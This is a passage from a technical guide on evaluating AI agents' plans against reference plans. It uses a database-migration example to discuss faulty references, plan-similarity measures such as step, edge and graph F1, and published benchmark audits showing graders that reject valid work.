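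A company that trains an agent on its own records has to separate the training data from the test data. The technical-service study splits its tickets by date and keeps all the turns of a ticket together. If it split them turn by turn, an agent could train on the end of a conversation and then be tested on the beginning.

### What to record with the plan

A bare list of steps leaves the grader to guess which differences matter. Here is R again, with the information that its author could have written down:

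| Step | Waits for | Reason | Essential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up | – | Someone can restore the data if the migration fails | Yes, unless the original stays untouched |
| 2. Enter maintenance mode | – | Nobody changes data during the migration | Yes, unless new writes also reach the new copy |
| 3. Migrate | 1, 2 | The company wants the new table structure | Yes |
| 4. Check row counts | 3 | Missing records come to light before users return | Some check is, but not necessarily this one |
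| 5. Lift maintenance mode | 4 | Users can work again | Only if the plan includes step 2 |
| 6. Notify users | 5 | The company asked for it | Yes |

R still has its flaw, but with these notes a grader can see that A is fine, because steps 1 and 2 don't depend on each other. It can also pass C, which leaves the original untouched and copies new writes to the replica. B fails because it changes the only copy of the data without a backup.

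The *dependencies* should also show what passes between the steps. In Nathan and colleagues' format, the instruction for a step marks where an earlier result belongs. For example, "(3)" stands for the output of step 3. Once the dependencies are in the file, a script can reject a plan in which a step depends on a later one before anyone reads it. The script can't check whether a listed dependency is necessary, and an author who adds unnecessary ones out of habit will cause false rejections.

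*Reasons* are most useful if the author writes them along with the steps. In Sun and colleagues' format, every tool call includes the tool, the values passed to it and the reason for the call. A good reason names the harm that the step prevents or the result that a later step needs. For a backup step, "so that someone can restore the data if the migration fails" is better than "for safety" because the grader can use it to work out what an alternative has to achieve.

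Neither format has a place for marking *essential steps*. To decide whether a step is essential, the author can ask whether the plan would still reach the goal within the constraints without it. For the row counts, the answer depends on whether the plan has another way of finding lost records. This is why the table gives conditions in several places instead of a plain yes or no.

R also depends on *assumptions* that don't belong to any one step. The company must be able to shut users out while the migration runs, and it must have room to store a backup. If the company has promised its customers uninterrupted service, R isn't valid, and C is the better plan. Writing the assumptions down lets a reviewer find such problems. The important assumptions should also go into the task, so that the agent plans for the same situation.

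Finally, the file should record who or what wrote the plan, when, and with which information and tools. Nathan and colleagues keep every distinct version that the loop produces. With this history, a team that doubts a reference can see whether the questionable step came from the first draft, a repair or a reviewer, and look for the same mistake in other plans by that author.

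## Faulty reference plans and how to catch them

The task forbids losing customer records, even if the migration stops halfway. R breaks this rule because it takes the backup before shutting users out. Suppose an engineer following R takes the backup at 10:00 and shuts users out at 10:30, and 40 new customers sign up in between. If the migration fails at 10:45 and the engineer restores the backup, their records are lost.

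Candidate A is the reference plan, R, with its steps in the correct order. It shuts users out before making the backup, so the backup contains every record. This makes A safer than R, but a grader that requires R's order will mark it down.

The notes in the previous section's table contain the same mistake. They list no prerequisite for the backup, which should wait for maintenance mode. A grader that relies on these notes accepts either order, so it passes A but also passes an agent that repeats R's mistake.

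The mistake is easy to make because backing up a large database can take hours, and doing it before the shutdown keeps the outage short. R would be safe if the company kept a log of every change, because the engineer could restore the backup and then replay the log. But neither R nor the task mentions a log.

### Five kinds of fault

R's fault is a *missing constraint*. Each step works and the plan reaches the goal, but it breaks a requirement along the way, so running it may not reveal the fault. *HelpMeOut* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks, includes action sequences with deliberate errors, such as omitted steps and steps in the wrong order. In seven of its error categories, every sequence had to pass a complete simulation despite its error.

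*A step that nobody can execute* is easier to find. *ProRAC* (2025) gives an example from ActionReasoningBench, a set of questions about whether a sequence of actions is possible. A hoist at one depot lifts a crate, and then a hoist at another depot has to put the same crate down. The second hoist isn't holding anything, so the sequence fails at step two, but the benchmark labels it executable.

A *wasteful route* is still a valid plan. Suppose R had a seventh step, a second backup that nobody needs. An agent that sensibly left it out would match only six of the seven steps, for a recall of 0.86. References copied from finished runs are especially prone to this. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) provides a reference sequence of tool calls for each of its customer-service tasks. The successful runs collected for training averaged 9.5 tool calls, against 5.2 in the references.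 The agents may have needed some of the extra calls to look things up, but using unedited runs as references would have made the references almost twice as long.

Sometimes the author *picks one reading of an ambiguous task without saying so*. The migration task requires agents to "tell the users when the work is done". R's author took this to mean sending a message afterwards, but it could also mean announcing the time in advance. An agent that emails the schedule the day before follows the second reading but misses step 6 of the reference.

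NATURAL PLAN has a similar problem. The benchmark's trip-planning references count a travel day as a day in both cities, according to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*. Two six-day stays with a flight between them therefore take 11 days. An agent that counts each day once needs 12, so it can't fit the trip into 11.

A reference can also depend on an interpretation that the task rules out. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent added the two remaining reservations, $402 and $306, and answered $708. It also made all five expected tool calls and left the database in the right state. It failed because the grader checked for $1,628, which includes flights the customer was canceling.

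Finally, a plan can *go out of date*. R assumes there is room for a backup, so its first step may become impossible if the database doubles in size over the next year. Steps can also become unnecessary, for example if a new version of the database software can safely change the table structure while users keep working. Anthropic mentions the same difficulty with research tasks, where the right answer shifts as the source material changes.

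These kinds of fault overlap, since an outdated plan may contain an impossible step. Whether the reference is still valid matters most for the grades. A valid but wasteful reference mainly lowers the grades of shorter plans. An invalid one also raises the grades of agents that make the same mistake, which distorts a ranking more.

### How often references are wrong

The closest figure for reference plans comes from Singh and colleagues. After a script had replayed their references to check that they ran, human reviewers still corrected 101 of them by changing wrong values, adding missing actions or removing unnecessary ones. The number of reviewed tasks is 580 in the main text and 884 in the appendix, so the share corrected was either 17% or 11%. These references are exact tool calls, and plans in ordinary language may well have a different error rate.

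Most other published error rates are for answers or tests. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) reviews the reference answers GPT-4 wrote for the math and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) audits SWE-bench Pro, a set of coding tasks graded by hidden tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists the June 2026 corrections to a set of very hard math problems. Vaghasiya and colleagues (July 2026) audited four benchmarks for agents that call tools.

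| Audit | Material | Share with a fault | What the faults concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | References that a script had already replayed | 101 of 580 or 884 (17% or 11%) | Plans, as sequences of tool calls |
| Krumdick and colleagues | References by GPT-4 | 15 of 40 (37.5%) | Answers |
| OpenAI | Coding tasks | 200 or 249 of 731 (27% or 34%) | Tests and task descriptions |
| Epoch AI | Math problems | 147 of 350 (42%) | Problems and their answers |
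| Vaghasiya and colleagues | Verdicts on agents' runs | 92 of 496 (18.5%) | Any part of the grader, including references |

None of the last four rows can serve as an estimate of the error rate of reference plans. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably do better on the same 40 questions. The 15 faulty references also include some that reach the right final answer through invalid reasoning. A reference plan can be faulty in a similar way if it reaches the right outcome but includes an unsafe step.

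OpenAI's two figures come from separate reviews. Researchers working with AI agents counted 200 broken tasks, and software engineers counted 249. Both groups looked only at the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so neither would have found faults in the other 445. SWE-bench Pro was meant as an improvement, and OpenAI had recommended it five months earlier in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), but has now withdrawn the recommendation.

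Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, yet an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page. After a human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. It doesn't say how many had a wrong answer and how many had a faulty statement.

In the tool-calling audit, disagreement with experts ranged from 9.8% on one benchmark to 30.5% on another. Much of it came from problems unrelated to references, such as graders that compared irrelevant details of the final state and model judges that credited work the agent hadn't done.

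If a model drafts the reference plans and nobody reviews them, 15% of them could plausibly be wrong. This is a guess based mainly on Singh and colleagues, and a team would do better to use its own figure once it has one.

### How faults can reverse a ranking

Let *e* be the share of tasks with a faulty reference. On the remaining tasks, an agent produces a valid plan with probability *a*, and the grader recognizes a valid plan with probability *c*, the coverage. On a task with a faulty reference, the agent reproduces the fault with probability *w* and gets the mark for it. The expected score is then

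score = (1 − *e*)*ac* + *ew*

This assumes that the grader never accepts an invalid plan when the reference is sound. It also assumes that a faulty reference is invalid, and that only plans with the same fault match it.

Suppose *e* = 0.15, *a* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.8 for two agents, X and Y, that differ only in how often they reproduce the faults. X does so with probability 0.05 and Y with probability 0.6.

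| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Marks from sound references | 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.612 | 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.612 |
| Marks from faulty references | 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075 | 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09 |
| Score | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Share of all plans that are valid | 90% | At most 82.5% |

X plans equally well on both kinds of task, so it is right 90% of the time. Y is wrong on at least 60% of the tasks with faulty references, so it is right on at most 40% of them. Its overall accuracy is therefore at most 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.825. Y still ranks eight points above X, even though it is the worse planner.

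Even a perfect agent, with *a* = 1 and *w* = 0, would score lower than Y, at 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. If Y's accuracy on the soundly referenced tasks dropped from 90% to 78%, it would still tie with X, although it would then be right on at most 72% of all tasks.

Adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't solve this. A larger test reduces the random variation in each score, but the expected gap stays at eight points, so the team would only become more confident in the wrong ranking.

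The example depends on the large difference in *w*. If all agents reproduced the faults equally often, they would gain the same number of marks and keep their order. A large difference is most likely if one agent resembles the author of the references. For instance, a model that habitually makes a backup before it shuts users out will write R as a reference and also propose R as an agent. Another model from the same developer might also propose R.

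Once the team has found the faulty references, it's better to repair them than to delete the tasks, because Y does badly on those tasks. Without them, X and Y both score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. With repaired references and the same coverage, X still scores 0.72, but Y scores at most 0.66.

### Checks before and after the first run

If a test copy of the system exists, somebody should run the reference plan there. *APIGen-MT* (2025) does this for customer-service tasks, in a useful order. A program first checks the plan's format and then simulates each action. It also turns the company's policies into small tests and applies them to the simulated run, which can reveal that an early action has put a later one against policy. Judges compare the effects of the actions with the user's request only after these checks.

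An ordinary run won't expose the flaw in R, because if the migration succeeds, nobody restores the backup and no records go missing. The engineer has to test the case the constraint covers, which is a failed migration. A script could keep adding customers to the test copy while the engineer follows R, until maintenance mode shuts it out. The engineer then interrupts the migration halfway, restores the backup and looks for every customer the script added. Customers added after the backup will be missing, whereas none will be missing if the engineer runs the same test with A.

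A reference plan can fail when it is run even if the plan is correct. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the reference scripts for 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents solve by typing commands, and 22 of the scripts failed the benchmark's own tests. Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to their own setup and excluded the tasks. They may be right, but a team that sees such a failure can't use the reference until it knows the cause.

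If there is no test system, an engineer can go through the plan on paper and write down what is true after each step. For R, the engineer would note after step 1 that a backup exists and that users can still make changes, which makes the problem fairly easy to see.

One check is to submit the reference plan to the grader as if an agent had written it. It should get full marks. If it doesn't, the fault lies in the format, the instructions to the judge or the matching rule. Zhang and colleagues tried this on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which a model judge checks answers against a list of facts. When they gave the judge the listed facts word for word, it still marked at least one as missing on 25 of 500 tasks.

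A grader should give an empty plan no marks, and this is worth testing. On 23 of 146 tasks in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing would get full marks, because the reference doesn't change the database and the grader has nothing else to check. They also submitted references with one step missing or one value slightly off, and on 33 other tasks the grader accepted at least one of these. For the migration, B can serve as the test with a missing step, because it is R without the backup.

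This check can't reveal that the reference plan R is wrong, because R matches itself perfectly even when it contains errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat passing such tests as necessary but not sufficient.

Someone who hasn't seen the reference should solve the same task, and a reviewer should compare the two plans. A second engineer might well write A. The reviewer would then have to ask why one plan puts the backup before the shutdown and the other puts it afterwards, and the answer exposes the flaw in R. If the second engineer wrote C instead, the reviewer would learn about another valid approach.

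Suppose two authors each write a reference plan for every task, each gets 15% of the tasks wrong, and their mistakes are independent. They will both be wrong on only 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2%, of the tasks. When only one is wrong, the plans will usually differ in a way that gives the reviewer a chance to notice the mistake. The calculation doesn't hold for two drafts by the same model, because it may misread the same sentence in the same way both times.

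A second solution can also show that a task is ambiguous. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on an answer and could pass the task themselves. If two engineers disagree about whether to notify users before or after the migration, the team should reword the task rather than pick one engineer's reading, because agents would still have to guess which order was intended.

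This check roughly doubles the cost of writing references. A team with little money could check only a random sample and the tasks where a mistake would be serious. The random sample also gives a first estimate of *e*.

Evaluators should review every task that strong agents fail, after the agents have produced plans but before anyone publishes or relies on the scores. Anthropic advises that a task is usually broken if a current model fails it in all of 100 attempts. Singh and colleagues gave selected tasks that every model had failed to a person, who succeeded. This shows that those tasks can be solved, but not that every reference is right.

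A low score can be mostly due to faulty grading. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results. A researcher found several problems, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With the problems fixed and a less restrictive setup for the agent, the model scored 95%.

The same could happen to X. It fails 38% of the tasks in the example, but only about a quarter of those failures are invalid plans. The rest are valid plans that the grader rejected because of limited coverage or a faulty reference.

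Reviewers should form their own opinion before they read anyone else's. In OpenAI's audit, five engineers judged each flagged task from its description, tests and reference solution before they looked at the automated analysis. For a plan, the reviewer could read the task and the agent's plan and decide whether the plan is valid before opening the reference. Vaghasiya and colleagues needed 89 hours of expert time for 496 tasks, or about 11 minutes each.

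Failures don't lead to every faulty reference, because an agent that reproduces the fault passes and nobody looks at the task. X's failures would lead a reviewer to 95% of the faulty references, but Y's to only 40%, so it's better to review the failures of several agents from different developers. The reviewer should also read a random sample of passes, since a team that checks only failures will mostly make corrections that raise scores. That sample can also help estimate the grader's error rates (see "Checking the grader and correcting its scores").

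It's risky to rely on a model judge to find faults in reference plans, because it may detect a wrong plan but may also grade by it (see "Using a language model to judge against the reference").

A corrected reference needs the same checks as a new one. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), a system for building tests for simulated robots, repeats its checks after a repair, including whether the starting state can be restored. Once they pass, it regenerates the reference run, the models' results and the overall scores. The starting state is especially important to check for old references. The team should rerun the checks whenever the tools, rules or data change, and perhaps once a year even if nothing changes. For R, the team would check whether the backup still fits on the disk.

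## Scoring how closely two plans match

A grader needs a rule for scoring how closely two plans match. Most rules count the steps the plans share, and some also account for the order of the steps or the dependencies between them. In the formulas below, the candidate plan has *m* steps, the reference plan has *n* steps, and *k* is the number of pairs of matching steps.

### The measures

*Exact match* is 1 if the two plans are identical and 0 otherwise.

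*Edit similarity* is 1 − *d* / max(*m*, *n*), where *m* and *n* are the numbers of steps in the two plans. The edit distance *d* is the smallest number of step insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one plan into the other. The fraction *d* / max(*m*, *n*) is the *normalized edit distance*.

*Step F1* ignores order. It is the harmonic mean of precision, *k* / *m*, and recall, *k* / *n*, which simplifies to 2*k* / (*m* + *n*).

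The other measures need a dependency graph, in which each step is a node and an edge (an arrow) leads from it to every step that must wait for it. *TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) scores plans for requests that call for up to ten software tools. Its *node F1* is step F1 with tools as the steps. Its *edge F1* uses the same formula but counts edges, which match only if the tools at both ends match.

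Qiao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation*, introduced the benchmark WorFBench and two stricter measures:

- *Chain F1* is 2*l* / (*m* + *n*), where *l* is the largest number of matched steps that the candidate puts in an order the reference allows.
- *Graph F1* is 2*g* / (*m* + *n*), where *g* is the size of the largest group of matched steps that have exactly the same arrows between them in both plans.

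For chain F1, their program tries at most 20 of the orders that the reference allows. That is just enough for the two chains of three steps in the earlier example, but not for longer chains.

### Scores for the migration plans

A's edit distance from R is 2, because undoing the swap takes two replacements. B's is 1, because it is missing the backup. C and R share only the row-count check and the message to users, so turning C into R takes three replacements and one insertion, a distance of 4. The longer plan in each comparison has six steps, so the edit similarities are 0.67 for A, 0.83 for B and 0.33 for C.

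For step F1, A matches all six steps and scores 1.00. B matches five and scores 10/11, or 0.91. C matches two and scores 4/11, or 0.36.

The last three rows of the table use the dependencies that R's author wrote down, which let the backup and maintenance mode come in either order. They treat A, B and C as plain lists in which each step depends on the one before it.

| Measure | A (valid) | B (invalid) | C (valid) |
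|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit similarity | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Step F1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Edge F1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Chain F1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Graph F1 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.36 |

No threshold on any of these measures accepts A and C while rejecting B. C always scores below B, except on exact match, where all three score 0. On three of the measures even A scores below B. (Some versions of edit distance count a swap of neighboring steps as one edit, which would only bring A level with B.)

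This is because all of these measures count what the plans share, regardless of which steps matter. If an agent leaves out one of R's six steps, edit similarity is 0.83 and step F1 is 0.91, whether the missing step is the backup or the message to users. C loses marks for omitting a backup that it doesn't need. Giving essential steps more weight can help with B, but not with C (see "Grading when several plans are valid").

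Adding dependencies to the comparison doesn't solve the problem, because they can be wrong or arbitrary too. A loses marks on edge F1 partly because its backup waits for maintenance mode, the dependency that R wrongly omits.

The TaskBench results may include a similar effect. Shen and colleagues sampled a graph of tools, then had GPT-4 write a request to fit it. In one of their three domains, everyday services such as web search and shopping, any of the 40 tools may follow any other. On the branching tasks in that domain, GPT-4 scored 0.96 for tools but only 0.42 for the arrows between them. It may have lost some of those marks by leaving out sampled dependencies that the request gave no strong reason to include.

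### Deciding which steps match

All of these scores depend on which steps the grader pairs up. If every step is a call to a named tool, a program can compare the names. The values passed to the tool matter too, since a backup saved to the disk that is about to fail could be lost. For the same GPT-4 plans with multimedia tools, Shen and colleagues report an F1 of 0.91 when only the tools had to match, 0.87 when the names of the settings also had to match, and 0.72 when their values did too.

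Steps in ordinary language are harder to pair. "Back up" and "Save a copy of the database" describe the same step but have no words in common. Qiao and colleagues use Sentence-BERT, a model that converts each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The pairing then works as follows:

1. The program calculates the similarity between every step of the candidate and every step of the reference.
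2. It discards pairs with a similarity below 0.6.
3. From the remaining pairs, it chooses the combination with the highest total similarity in which no step appears twice.

The last rule prevents a candidate that checks the row counts three times from getting credit for three steps.

The threshold in the second rule is a judgment call. If it is too high, the grader rejects harmless rewording, and if it is too low, the grader pairs steps that do different things. For example, a grader could reasonably pair "Migrate" in R with "Migrate the replica" in C or keep them separate. They are separate in the scores above. Pairing them would raise C's edit similarity to 0.50 and its step F1 to 0.55, still well below B's scores.

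Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *WorkflowPerturb*, measured how much wording alone can affect the score. They had language models make controlled changes to 4,973 reference plans from WorFBench, then compared each changed plan with the original. They used the same Sentence-BERT model as Qiao and colleagues, but with a threshold of 0.8. Rewording half the steps, with no other changes, lowered graph F1 below 1 for 59% of the plans, and the lowest score was 0.27.

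BLEU, a translation score based on shared words, handled rewording much worse than graph F1 did. BLEU averaged 0.52 when 30% of the steps were missing and 0.50 when half the steps were reworded, so it can't be used to distinguish a plan with missing steps from a paraphrase. Graph F1 averaged 0.76 and 0.85 in the same two cases.

A model judge can also do the pairing, as in the contact-center study. It can take the context into account, but the pairing may change between runs.

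### How step size changes the score

Suppose an agent writes plan A in four steps instead of six: "Shut users out and back up", "Migrate and check the row counts", "Lift maintenance mode" and "Notify users". The plan is the same, but each step can match only one reference step. If the grader matches each combined step to one of the two reference steps it covers, four steps match and step F1 is 8/10, or 0.80. If the combined steps are too unlike any reference step to match, only two steps match and F1 is 0.40. Either way, plan A now scores below plan B.

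Splitting a step also lowers the score. If the agent replaces "Notify users" with separate steps for drafting, approving and sending the message, the plan has eight steps and at most six of them match. Step F1 is then at most 0.86.

Kanda and colleagues found that merging steps lowers the score more than deleting them does:

| Average graph F1 | 10% of steps | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps deleted | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
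| Steps merged into others | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Steps reworded | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

A plan that is missing half its steps therefore scores higher on average than one that merges all the work into half as many steps. Kanda and colleagues treat merging as a flaw because, in their setting, each step should correspond to one tool call. That makes sense for a plan that software will execute, but less so for one that an engineer will read.

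The simplest remedy is to set the step size in advance, for example at one tool call per step, and tell the agent. This may not be enough, because WorFBench requires the smallest steps an agent can execute, and Qiao and colleagues still found that wrong step size was one of the four typical errors in GPT-4's low-scoring plans.

An agent can also learn the step size and style of a set of references. Qiao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2-7B, on WorFBench plans, which raised its average graph F1 from 0.44 to 0.70, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4. On database tasks left out of the training, it scored 0.49, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4. Some of the gain probably came from familiarity with how the references are written. But the small model's plans also helped GPT-4 when it received them as guidance, raising its score on one set of simulated household tasks from 27 to 41 out of 100.

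### The contact-center ratings

These are the cutoffs for the seven ratings that Nathan and colleagues use. The last column shows where the migration plans would fall.

| Rating | Step F1 | Migration plan |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely Good | Above 95% | A |
| Very Good | Above 85% | B |
| Good | Above 75% | |
| Acceptable | Above 60% | |
| Bad | Above 45% | |
| Very Bad | Above 30% | C |
| Extremely Bad | 30% or less | |

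The study's model judge gave the same rating as the human annotators on 73 of 80 validation plans. This agreement rate may be slightly high because Nathan and colleagues also used the validation questions to tune the judge. The rate only measures agreement about closeness to the reference, and a careful annotator using this scale would also rate B "Very Good".

The best model, o3-mini, got one of the top two ratings on 49.75% of the questions, at least "Good" on 66%, and at least "Acceptable" on 80%. Nathan and colleagues say the test set has 500 questions, but then every percentage would be a multiple of 0.2. The published figures fit 98 out of 197. With 197 questions, the margin of error is about seven percentage points in either direction.

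The 49.75% measures how often plans closely match their references, not how often they succeed. It includes plans like B and excludes plans like C, so the number of bad plans could be higher or lower than the score suggests. Finding out would require checking the plans directly. Human experts probably wouldn't score 100% either, since the annotators' separate references didn't always match closely.

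The same rating can also mean different things for plans of different lengths. If the reference has 11 steps and the candidate leaves out one, F1 is 20/21, or just above 95%, and the plan is rated "Extremely Good" even if the missing step is the backup. If the reference has a single step and the candidate adds a second, F1 is about 67%, and the plan is rated only "Acceptable" even if the extra step is harmless.

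On questions whose reference has no dependencies between steps, o3-mini reached the top two ratings only 7% of the time, compared with about 63% on questions with one or two layers of dependencies. No model exceeded 15% on the questions without dependencies. This may be partly because plans without dependencies are often short, so a single unmatched step lowers their score a lot.

The ranking of the models depends on the measure as well. Nathan and colleagues also had the judge score the plans on seven qualities, such as whether each tool suits its instruction and whether each step is a single operation. On the total of these scores, o3-mini came 13th out of 14. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first, although only 19.8% of its plans reached the top two ratings for closeness. A team choosing a model should therefore decide which of these qualities it needs before looking at a ranking.

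### What the measures are good for

These measures are cheap. By contrast, Kanda and colleagues estimate that one call to a GPT-4o judge costs half a cent to one cent and takes a few seconds, which adds up for a team that rechecks thousands of plans after every software update. If a program does the pairing, the formulas also always give the same two plans the same score, so any change in the score comes from a change in the plans.

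Shen and colleagues report strong average correlations between their measures and human evaluations, with a Kendall's τ of 0.89 and a Spearman's ρ of 0.78. (τ is usually the smaller of the two, so these figures may be swapped.) But a measure with a high overall correlation can still give an unusual plan like C the wrong score.

Using a score as an automatic gate is riskier. Kanda and colleagues suggest, as a starting point, an alert whenever graph or chain F1 falls below 0.75. The alert missed 41.6% of the plans with 30% of the steps removed, and it went off for 21.5% of the plans with half the steps only reworded. It went off for 2.9% of the plans with 10% of the steps removed. They chose the threshold to let such small changes pass, but in a plan of up to ten steps, 10% means one missing step. This gate would pass B but not C.

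The list of unmatched steps is often more useful than the score. For B, the list has one entry, "Back up", and an engineer can work out in a minute or so whether the plan protects the data in another way. For C, the list is longer, so the engineer should read the whole plan.

He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *TRAJECT-Bench*, use several measures together to find out where agents go wrong. Their benchmark has 5,670 requests and 1,228 tools, and they score the agent's tool calls rather than a plan written in advance. They removed tools that duplicated each other so that an agent wouldn't lose marks for choosing an equivalent one. Three of their measures compare the calls with a reference:

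- *Exact match* requires the same tools as the reference.
- *Inclusion* is the share of the reference's tools that the agent called, so it is a form of recall.
- *Tool usage* measures whether the values passed to the tools match.

Claude 4 had an exact match on 84.6% of requests that clearly stated what was needed, but only 44.5% when the same needs were implied. Inclusion fell less, from 0.86 to 0.67, and tool usage hardly changed, from 0.84 to 0.79. The main difficulty was therefore finding all the necessary tools rather than filling in their settings.

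The measures can also distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the software around it. In one experiment, a search program picked 20 tools for each request, and Claude 4 could choose only from those. On the indirect requests, the search found 58% of the necessary tools, and exact match fell to about 3%. A better model wouldn't have helped much, because many of the necessary tools weren't available to it.

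He and colleagues then read failed cases and found that agents confused similar tools, ignored which settings a tool accepts, made unnecessary calls or misunderstood what the user wanted. Comparing the measures can also help identify the cause. An unnecessary call prevents an exact match but doesn't lower inclusion, so a high inclusion score with a low exact-match score can point to unnecessary calls.

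Their results also include final answers, which a model judge compared with the correct ones. GPT-5 mini had an exact match on only 15.5% of the indirect requests but answered 38% correctly, so it reached the right answer with a different set of tools on at least 22% of them. It may have followed another valid plan, or it may have produced part of the answer without looking it up, and the similarity scores don't show which.

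## Valid plans that the reference rejects

Candidate C would protect the customer data, but none of the measures in the previous section ranks it above the unsafe candidate B. The studies below measured how often graders make this kind of mistake. They looked at finished computer tasks and short factual answers rather than plans, so their rates are only a rough guide to how often grading against a reference plan would produce the same mistake.

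### How often graders reject sound work

OSWorld-Verified is a set of tasks on a desktop computer, such as changing a browser setting or editing a spreadsheet. After each run, a script checks whether the computer is in the expected state. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked the scripts' verdicts on 361 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had attempted. They examined every run that the scripts had passed and found none that should have failed. Two researchers then reviewed the runs that the scripts had failed. One found 37 that had actually succeeded, the other found 35, and they agreed on 34.

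The scripts had passed 202 runs (55.9%) and failed the other 159. About 21% of those failures were false rejections, and correcting them raises the agent's score to 65.4%. The correction also makes the automatic verifier that Cui and colleagues were testing look better, raising its precision from 79.2% to 94.0%, so a second review by outsiders would be good.

Cui and colleagues give an example of each of three causes:

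- *The script assumed one solution.* The task was to switch the Chrome browser to Korean. The agent did it with typed commands instead of the menus, and the script failed it.
- *The list of accepted answers was incomplete.* The agent had to name a photo after the mountain in it. The script accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg", but not the agent's "Mount Huashan.jpg".
- *The task was ambiguous.* The agent had to add a column to a table that filled columns A and B. It used column D, and the script looked only at column C.

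The last example is debatable, since many people would call the empty column a mistake. Any count of false rejections depends on how reviewers settle such cases.

OSWorld's scripts check the result, so in principle they accept any way of reaching it. A grader that compares plans step by step could well reject valid plans more often.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) studied short factual questions. In one test, a model judge compared 624 answers with lists of reference answers. It rejected 66 correct answers and accepted 5 wrong ones. Most of the 66 wrong rejections occurred where the reference list was incomplete.

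The main problem was the references rather than the judges' own ability. In 26 cases, human annotators found an answer factually correct although a dataset's reference-based labels marked it wrong. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges that received facts from an independent search gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

When most of a grader's errors go in the same direction, they don't cancel out and can lead a team to a bad decision. Feng and colleagues had two models state their confidence in each answer, then looked for the best way to adjust those confidences. They measured the results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the truth (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The adjusted confidences scored 0.239 better than the originals when exact matching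 decided which answers were correct, but 0.103 worse when people judged the same 141 answers.

Exact matching had missed 42% of the correct answers, which made low confidence seem justified. If a system accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, the adjustment would make it lose 57 correct answers per 100 and reject only about 8 more wrong ones. In a repeat with new questions, the disadvantage shrank to 0.017, which is compatible with no difference. A company could make a similar mistake if it used a reference plan to tune how confident an agent must be before acting without approval. It would then send many good plans to a human unnecessarily.

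### Why a match tells more than a mismatch

An agent's plan is valid if it has the same steps in the same order as a valid reference plan. A plan that differs from the reference may be invalid, or it may be one of the many other valid plans (see "When a reference plan is the right way to grade"), and the comparison can't show which.

Suppose 60 of an agent's 100 plans are valid. The grader matches 30 of the 60 valid plans to the reference, so its coverage is 50%, and it wrongly matches one of the 40 invalid plans.

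| | Valid plans | Invalid plans | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 30 | 1 | 97% |
| No match | 30 | 39 | 43% |

Before the comparison, each of these plans had a 60% chance of being valid. Matching the reference raises that chance to 97%, while a mismatch lowers it only to 43%.

The general rule uses the odds that a plan is valid, meaning the number of valid plans for each invalid one. If *c* is the coverage and *f* is the share of invalid plans that the grader accepts, a match multiplies these odds by *c* / *f*, and a mismatch multiplies them by (1 − *c*) / (1 − *f*). In the example, *c* is 0.5 and *f* is 1/40, so a match multiplies the odds by 20 and a mismatch about halves them. A mismatch is strong evidence of a fault only when coverage is close to 100%. At 95% coverage, it would cut the odds to about a twentieth of their previous value.

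Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in EVOUNA, a dataset of five systems' answers to factual questions. Each answer is labeled correct or incorrect according to whether it agrees with the references. Annotators looked up the facts for a sample of the answers without seeing the references or labels. They estimate that about 4% of the answers labeled correct were wrong and about 30% of those labeled incorrect were right.

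The pattern depends on a strict matching rule. On the same sample, Feng and colleagues compared several automatic graders, including BEM, a model trained to recognize when two answers are equivalent:

| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1% | 82% |
| Model judge with the references (verdict of correct or incorrect) | 3% | 20% |
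| Checks whether the answer contains a reference | 6% | 28% |
| BEM | 40% | 15% |

BEM rejects the fewest correct answers of the four, but its acceptance of an answer is much weaker evidence that the answer is correct. Grading against a reference plan involves the same trade-off. If the threshold is loose enough to accept B, a match is poor evidence that the data is safe. Even a strict rule doesn't help if the reference is faulty.

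### Do stronger agents lose more?

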